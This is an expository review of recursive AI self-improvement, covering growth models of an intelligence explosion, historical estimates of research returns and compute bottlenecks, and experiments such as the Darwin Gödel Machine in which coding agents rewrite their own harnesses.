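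A verifier helps only with what it can check. The rules of Go stay the same however strong the players become, but a system that improves across many fields may also have to improve its own tests. Zenil and colleagues warn that such a system could then mistake agreement with itself for progress. Training a new AI model and testing it provides an outside check, but none of the theorems determines how much time and compute each round takes.

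### A model in which self-improvement is efficient

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a more encouraging model. It has a finite number of programs, one of which is the best, and each program generates others at random with its own fixed probabilities. The current program generates candidates until one has a better score, which then replaces it. A program's score is the average number of steps the whole process takes to get from it to the best program. A program can therefore score well by producing good designers, even if it rarely produces the best program directly.

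In an example with four programs, one generates each of the four with equal probability. On its own, it would need four attempts on average to find the best program. But it may first find another program that generates the best one three times out of four. Letting that program take over whenever it is found reduces the average to about 2.7 attempts.

Wang also simulated random collections of up to about a million programs. Doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps to the search, whereas with blind guessing it would double the number of steps. In this model, better designers make the search for still better ones efficient.

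Wang calculated all the scores in advance, which takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. A real designer would need a quick way to recognise which candidates will be good designers themselves, which Wang describes as an open problem. It is also unclear how the model would behave if the scores were noisy or biased, as test results are for real AI systems.

Of these results, the number of steps in Wang's simulation comes closest to a rate of improvement, but it depends on randomly chosen probabilities, not on facts about AI design. Ord's theorem on generation time concerns speed more directly, but it assumes a model of growth. The other theorems limit what a designer can know for certain about its successors, or what a loop can achieve without outside information. An AI company that keeps collecting data, tests its models and accepts some mistakes could improve them quickly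 or slowly without contradicting any of these theorems.

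## What growth models say, and what they assume

A growth model links the speed of progress to the amount of research and to how far the technology has already come. Most recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in these models usually means the efficiency of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. β, which is above zero, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth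 rate halves whenever A quadruples.

So with a fixed staff, percentage growth always slows down. Jones argues that technology rose exponentially for so long because it also allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of researchers. AI could increase the number of researchers much faster, because a company can run as many copies of a program as its chips allow.

### AI systems as the researchers

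Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If they become twice as efficient, they supply twice as much labour, so L = CA, where C is the compute that runs them. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

where k combines the constants. Whenever efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth exponent p is above 1, and growth accelerates until A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before, although growth never stops.

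Many economists state the condition in terms of the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the input makes AI systems about 2.3 times as efficient. That is more than enough to double the input again, so progress speeds up. Since p = 1 + β(r − 1), r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, and both mean that λ is larger than β.

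Ord writes r for the exponent p, which can cause confusion. The returns ratio shows only whether growth accelerates, not how strongly. A ratio of 1.2 gives p = 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only p = 1.02 if β is 0.1.

A one-time purchase of more chips does not change p. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of chips makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at every level of efficiency, but whether progress then speeds up or slows down still depends on λ and β. Burtsev finds the same in a separate model.

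### How much a small error matters

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes in total.

| Doublings completed | p = 1.1 | p = 1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 34 | 36 | 39 |
| 5 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| 10 | 90 | 120 | 167 |
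| 20 | 134 | 240 | 502 |

After about three years, the fast case (p = 1.1) is only five months ahead of the slow case (p = 0.9). But a roughly thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes 90 months in the fast case and 167 in the slow one. In the fast case, efficiency becomes infinite after about 179 months, before the slow case has completed its eleventh doubling.

If β is 0.5, the whole difference depends on whether λ is 0.6 or 0.4, and current estimates are much too rough to distinguish these values. A forecast from this equation can therefore be off by many years even if the equation is exactly right.

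The equation may well be inexact. It assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research, that λ and β stay constant, and that each improvement takes effect immediately. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

### More labour or better researchers

Since A stands for efficiency, the model describes an increase in AI labour, not in AI intelligence. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably improve both efficiency and intelligence.

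But it is a lower bound only if more labour can do what the research requires. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in Jones's equation enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, capability has a narrower meaning than usual: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency keeps its usual meaning but covers only those tasks.

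Improving only the capability of AI systems, or only their efficiency, can speed up research only so far. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its AI systems can do half of the research tasks. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour only frees the 1,000 people to work on the other half, so research at most doubles. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, the limit is higher, at about 5.9 times the original amount under Tadepalli's main assumption. Only greater capability can raise this limit further. If the AI systems can instead do every task, but the company's chips can run only the equivalent of 500 people, research can rise by at most half, and only greater efficiency or more chips would help.

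An explosion in this model therefore requires the returns ratios for efficiency and capability to both be above 1. In the long run, the lower ratio determines whether growth accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates the ratio for capability using METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

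The central estimates of the two ratios are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both ratios exceed 1, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

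Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since it depends only on which ratio is lower. But that finding relies heavily on METR's tasks, which may not resemble the work of AI researchers. If each doubling of the horizon automated 60% of the remaining work, the 48-fold rise in the horizon between March 2025 and November 2026 would have automated more than 99% of the work that only people could do at the start. AI companies could check whether anything like that has happened. If it hasn't, capability may be a tighter bottleneck than the estimate suggests.

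The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could be a tighter bottleneck than either. If AI systems became better than any person at choosing what to research, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency on that task.

### Several feedback loops at once

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the assumption that the exponents never change. They work with elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. More efficient algorithms affect the speed of further progress directly, because earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also affect it indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and therefore more useful for research. With compute and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates if

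direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the speed of progress by 0.5%. Suppose it also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the speed by another 0.3%. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so the percentage growth rate rises. In Jones's equation with AI labour, this total is p.

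The strength of the loop does not depend on how we scale capability, which is one attraction of the condition. If we replaced every capability score by its square, the 2% would become 4% and the 0.3% would become 0.15%, but their product would stay at 0.6. So we could in principle find out whether efficiency gains are accelerating without agreeing on a unit of intelligence. Whether capability itself is accelerating still depends on the scale.

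The total can be above 1 for a while and then fall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI systems are good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. For example, if two necessary steps each use half of the compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Some components also have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get only twice as fast.

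The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a test can quickly show what works, without improving as fast at tasks whose results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

All these calculations treat AI software as a single field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

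A network of fields can accelerate even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose that a 1% advance in software raises the speed of progress by 0.8% in software and 0.3% in chip design, and that a 1% advance in chip design raises it by 0.8% in chip design and 0.3% in software. Each field would slow down on its own, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both advance by 1%, the speed of progress in each rises by 1.1%, which is enough for them to accelerate. This requires each field to speed up the other. If better chips did nothing for software research, progress in software would slow down, and chip design would eventually slow down with it.

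Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about companies that learn from each other. The AI industry could be in a self-reinforcing loop even if no company would be in one by itself, so a company that measures only its own loop could miss the industry's.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other fields. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation gives good reason to think that small gains in other fields can matter a great deal. The six-year figure is much less certain, especially because some of the feedback loops run through the wider economy, where companies must earn or borrow money and build things before the next round can begin. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out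 of their main calculation partly because they expect them to be slower.

### What it takes to reach infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. This might happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for instance because they learn a little from one another.

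The difference is easiest to see from the doubling times. If the nth doubling takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first ten take about 35 months and the first thousand about 90. Infinitely many would take forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many fit into 24 months.

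Ord's more important objection is that real improvements come in steps. A company has to build a successor before it can use it to design the next one, but in the equation every tiny gain speeds up progress immediately. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is only 2 after one year. Over the next four years it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is extremely fast growth, but A always remains finite.

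To cover generations of different lengths, Ord proves a theorem. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue forever.

If only finitely many generations can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, capability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many can finish and their total gain has no upper limit, capability passes every level before that date.

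Whether capability reaches infinity in a finite time depends little on the size of the gains. In one model, generation n lasts 1/n years and multiplies the current capability, A, by 2^A, so a system at level 10 produces one at level 10,240. Capability never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the generation times add up without limit. In another model, generation n lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability. Capability then reaches infinity in about 101 years, because all the generations fit into that time and their gains add up without limit.

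Ord takes an example of such growth from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, like the generations in Chalmers's example. Speed becomes infinite after four years. Hans Moravec later showed that this can happen without exponential improvement. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

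This is a strong assumption because it requires every stage of the work, including making the new chips, to speed up along with the researchers.

### Which limits would come first

Ord considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely limit. He expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do nearly all the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate than at first, provided each generation still adds the same percentage to capability. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

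Burtsev's model contains a similar limit. Suppose each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large after one pass through the feedback loop. If a development cycle takes a year, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% a year, even if the research itself takes almost no time. Only a shorter cycle can raise this limit.

The ceiling might be far below the highest possible intelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than what physics allows, and the best neural network may be much worse than the best algorithm. Training data may contain too little about some skills, particularly those people find hard to put into words. Growth might also stop earlier because of weaknesses in the first system. In Burtsev's model, growth can stop gradually. As the opportunities within one approach to AI run out, improvements get harder to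 find and progress stops reinforcing itself, though a major new idea could restart the process.

Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade's progress would happen every year. That could be dangerous even if growth did not accelerate after the initial jump.

### What measurements of growth can establish

Whether growth looks faster than exponential often depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. Suppose a system's score starts at 2 and rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in successive years. This growth is faster than exponential. If we take base-2 logarithms, the scores become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth.

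Ord shows that singular growth is much less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a score reaches infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does so at the same date, so we can define singular growth without deciding which of the two is the right measure of intelligence. This works only for pairs of scales on which growth without limit on one implies growth without limit on the other. A time horizon can become infinite when a success rate reaches 100%, so growth can be singular on the first scale but not on the second.

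This is of limited practical use, because nobody can observe growth all the way to infinity. Ord also shows that returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, unless we assume the form of the equation. Suppose we measured p perfectly during the first ten doublings and it was always 1.1. Growth would be singular if p stayed there, but if p then fell to 0.9 and stayed there, growth would slow down from then on, and the measurements so far would be the same in both cases. Likewise, a p of 0.9 today doesn't rule out an explosion later.

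Ord still treats a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against one. He also recommends looking at how p has been changing and how far generation times could fall. Governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

A forecast for the next few years depends on p staying roughly constant for as long as the forecast runs, but not on what would happen at infinity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That record covers about nine and a half doublings, nearly as many as the ten-doubling forecasts in the table but less than half as many as the twenty-doubling ones. People did most of that research, and λ could be different for AI systems, which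 might duplicate each other's work more or less than people do.

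## What the record of past research shows

Growth models need values for λ and β, but nobody has yet observed a long series of AI systems each designing the next. Researchers have therefore looked for these values in records of how the human brain evolved and how chess programs, computer chips and AI software improved.

### Brains and chess programs

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky infers that a large gain in ability does not need exponentially more hardware, because five million years of evolution produced one without making the brain a hundred times larger. Evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if every step were much harder than the last.

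Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, for example to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He admits that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

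He also sets out the sceptical reading, that humans achieve more than chimpanzees mostly because they are far more numerous and pass on knowledge through speech and writing. If so, the Moon landing is weak evidence about what a better individual brain can do, and learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a gain that happens only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have gone only a little way past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one another. With only one such species to study, we can't separate the effect of better brains from that of larger numbers and shared knowledge.

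Natural selection also works very differently from an engineer. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Selection has no foresight, so each intermediate step has to be useful in itself, and it favors traits that increase the number of descendants, whether or not they improve thinking. A problem that was easy for selection could therefore be hard for engineers, and vice versa. The evidence is also biased, because evolution can only be studied by observers on planets where it produced intelligence. Finally, *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*, so human evolution contained no loop of the kind Good imagined.

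The playing strength of human-designed chess programs rose linearly, which Felten took as a sign of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky agrees that returns diminish for hardware, since an unchanged program needs exponentially more computing power to search linearly deeper. But algorithms also improved. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion.

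*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a conversion for the chess program Stockfish in which doubling computing power adds about 99 rating points. At that rate, the 500-point lead is equivalent to about 33 times as much computing power. Deep Rybka 3 had only a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power, so by this rough estimate its algorithms were about 160 times as efficient. The comparison still leaves out how much work the programmers put in, so it cannot show whether improvements were getting harder to find.

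Yudkowsky lists about a dozen such histories, some with steeply diminishing returns and others without, and warns against choosing the one that best fits an existing view. Economists have measured research effort along with progress instead of building the common model he proposed.

### How many researchers an advance takes

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

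This is closer to evidence for an explosion than against it. Research effort increased 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same forty years or so. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count, which puts the returns ratio r at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, with the warning that both may be somewhat too high.

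Thorstad is right that the effort behind Moore's law grew steeply, but the number of transistors grew much faster. On these figures, a self-improvement loop that worked by designing better chips could accelerate, although each round would also need new factories.

The figures for the US economy as a whole are much less favourable. From 1948 to 2014, productivity rose by 1.4% a year while research input rose by 5.2%. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 from the same data with a different statistical method.

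But Erdil and colleagues also found only weak evidence in the data that research input affects productivity. A model in which research input has no effect fits almost as well (p = 0.13). Research input and productivity rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The estimate of r is reasonably precise only if we already believe that more research raises productivity, which is sensible but doesn't come from these data.

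Much of the difficulty is in measuring how much research was done. Bloom and colleagues measured this by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, which treats a graduate of 1949 as equal to one of 2014. They wanted to include the falling price of light but left it out because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add these up.

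It is also unclear where a field ends. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nobody. Faster growth in effort means a lower r for the same progress. Measuring effort by spending is no easier, since doubling a research budget may partly raise salaries.

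### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish. They measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed for the same strength, and research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily be slightly above 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the tests (23%) would have given 2.4, but that shortcut is reliable only when both have grown steadily for a long time. The number of tests also measures experiments more than thought, since it would not have changed if twice as many developers had run the same tests.

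For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people who published papers on the subject. They began with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that single observation. This narrowed the range a good deal, but one observation can't test whether the growth equation is right.

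In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. They have still made their own estimates, which Tadepalli lists next to a newer one from October 2026.

| Field | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
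| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

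Most of the central estimates are above 1, but six of the eight ranges include values above and below it. The estimates are also not fully independent, because several are based on the same records of progress.

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision figure, which they consider the most relevant of the five from Erdil and colleagues. They raise it, perhaps by up to a factor of two, because companies also improve models after the main training run and make them run faster. They consider another factor of two plausible for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't measure. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they reduce to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers' compute for experiments grew in the past but would not grow in a software-only explosion. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and together they affect the result more than the original measurement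 does. A second Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), draws heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates, so its central value of 1.2 is not independent confirmation of the first paper's result.

The final range covers very different futures. If AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before if r were 0.5, and about 30% less time than the one before if r were 2.

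Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 comes from dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. This is the shortcut that was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish. The efficiency figure also pools four sources that differ widely. Prices of openly available models suggest that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, two studies of training compute suggest about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold, and the fourth source suggests only 9%.

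That low figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute, and only a factor of about 2.6 was the same at every scale. If we counted only the latter, r would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic for a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips, because it could still discover methods that work well at its own scale. Still, the study suggests that much of the apparent progress in software came from having more hardware to run it on.

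### When researchers multiply but compute does not

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and it needs compute to test them. If AI takes over the thinking, the supply of labour could rise a thousandfold while the chips stay the same. How much this would help depends on whether extra labour can replace missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the possibilities with a standard formula from economics:

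Research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. At σ = 0 it cannot adjust, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. When σ is large, one input easily replaces the other.

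If the two inputs have equal weight and labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 266-fold at σ = 2, about 32-fold at σ = 1, and only twofold at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise it further.

Any value below 1 implies such a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold if σ is about 0.83. A month would then bring more than two years' progress at today's pace, though this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense. The same post quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other.

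In Whitfill and Wu's theory, the critical value of σ is 1. If σ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, as in the models without experiments. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops mattering, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

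To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during this time, so they could check how far the companies shifted from one to the other. They tried two versions of the formula:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
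| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

In the first version, labour replaces compute easily and a software explosion is possible, while in the second, labour is useless without more experiments. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions differ because compute got cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

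Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results. With data from DeepMind alone, for example, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, below their critical value. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the first estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. So the evidence for easy substitution is weak even in the version that supports it.

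The second version has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of their training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change.

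Better data might not settle which version to use, because the choice depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought points out that more efficient software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a model as good as GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Doubling efficiency would then double the number of experiments as well as the labour, and fixed hardware would constrain research much less. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the extra efficiency goes into making those models more powerful, and the number of experiments stays the same.

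OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large supply of AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. But the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the most valuable changes show their full benefit only at large scale, so a designer could easily reject them after a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ more directly with randomised trials, which could vary the compute that researchers receive without waiting for market prices to change.

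### Falling costs and unchanged designers

Progress is easier to observe than its causes. Forethought cites an informal analysis of the cost of running language models of equal performance. From November 2021, the amount of text a dollar buys doubled about every 3.6 months, so the price fell about tenfold a year.

This is remarkably fast, but to calculate r we also need to know how much research effort grew. A tenfold fall in price means that what a dollar buys doubled about 3.3 times. If research effort grew 2.4-fold over the same year, r would be about 2.6. If effort also grew tenfold, r would be exactly 1 for the same fall in price. The price also reflects cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. The 3.2-fold figure that allows for cheaper hardware would give an r of about 1.4 if effort grew 2.4-fold, but this still credits researchers with gains that may have come from larger experiments.

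Even if research effort could be measured perfectly, the data on chips, chess and AI software would contain almost no cases in which the designers themselves became much more able. As Yudkowsky notes, essentially unchanged human brains have produced all the technology in recorded history. The data therefore show what happens when there are more designers, or when they have better tools and more compute. Evolution did improve brains, but the process that produced them was still natural selection.

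An estimate of r based on the number of human researchers could be too low for AI designers if more capable designers choose better experiments or see possibilities that no number of ordinary researchers would find. The estimate could be too high if thousands of copies of one model all have the same ideas.

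## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Researchers have begun to test what happens when the designer itself improves, by letting AI systems modify themselves or train other models. These experiments are tiny compared with the work of an AI company, but they allow controlled comparisons, which historical evidence does not.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task on which the agent failed and suggests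 a general improvement. The agent then edits its own harness, but not the language model, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. To find out what caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

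| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: only the latest agent continues | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far has offspring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In one version of the system, the starting agent makes all the changes, so the agents get better at programming but the designer stays the same. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full system, so only about a third of the improvement came from having better designers. An unchanged designer could have found the rest by trying repeatedly. On Polyglot, better designers account for 10 of the 24 points gained. They also produced fewer broken agents, with 51% of new agents in the full system still able to edit code on SWE-bench, compared with 32.5% when the starting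 agent made all the changes.

Each version had 80 iterations, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed designer cost about $10,000. With twice the money, the fixed designer might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had already tapered off.

Switching to a better language model can raise an agent's score as much as the whole self-modification loop does. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents from the Polyglot runs with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. When they put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the original harness instead, it scored 32.0%, slightly more than o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of self-modification.

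Some of the improvements transferred well. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The harness that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It added 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and with two stronger models it added just over one point on Polyglot, or about three of the 225 tasks. It may mostly have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the stronger models did not have.

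### Whether the best performers are the best designers

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving its own code. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), warns that this does not follow, because a loop can keep producing better agents without getting any better at improving them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each run, they compared each agent's score with the best score any of its descendants had reached.

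An agent's own score was only weakly related to how good its best descendant became. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. An agent's own score therefore accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance.

This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The result seems to count against it, though the true relation could be stronger than the measured one for two reasons. First, the scores are noisy. Even after 60 tests, chance alone moves an agent's score by about six points, and the total improvement in these SWE-bench runs was only 10 to 17 points. Second, earlier agents tend to have lower scores but more descendants. The starting agent, for example, has a low score, but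 every other agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent the loop produced. This pattern would lower the correlation even if better programmers were better designers.

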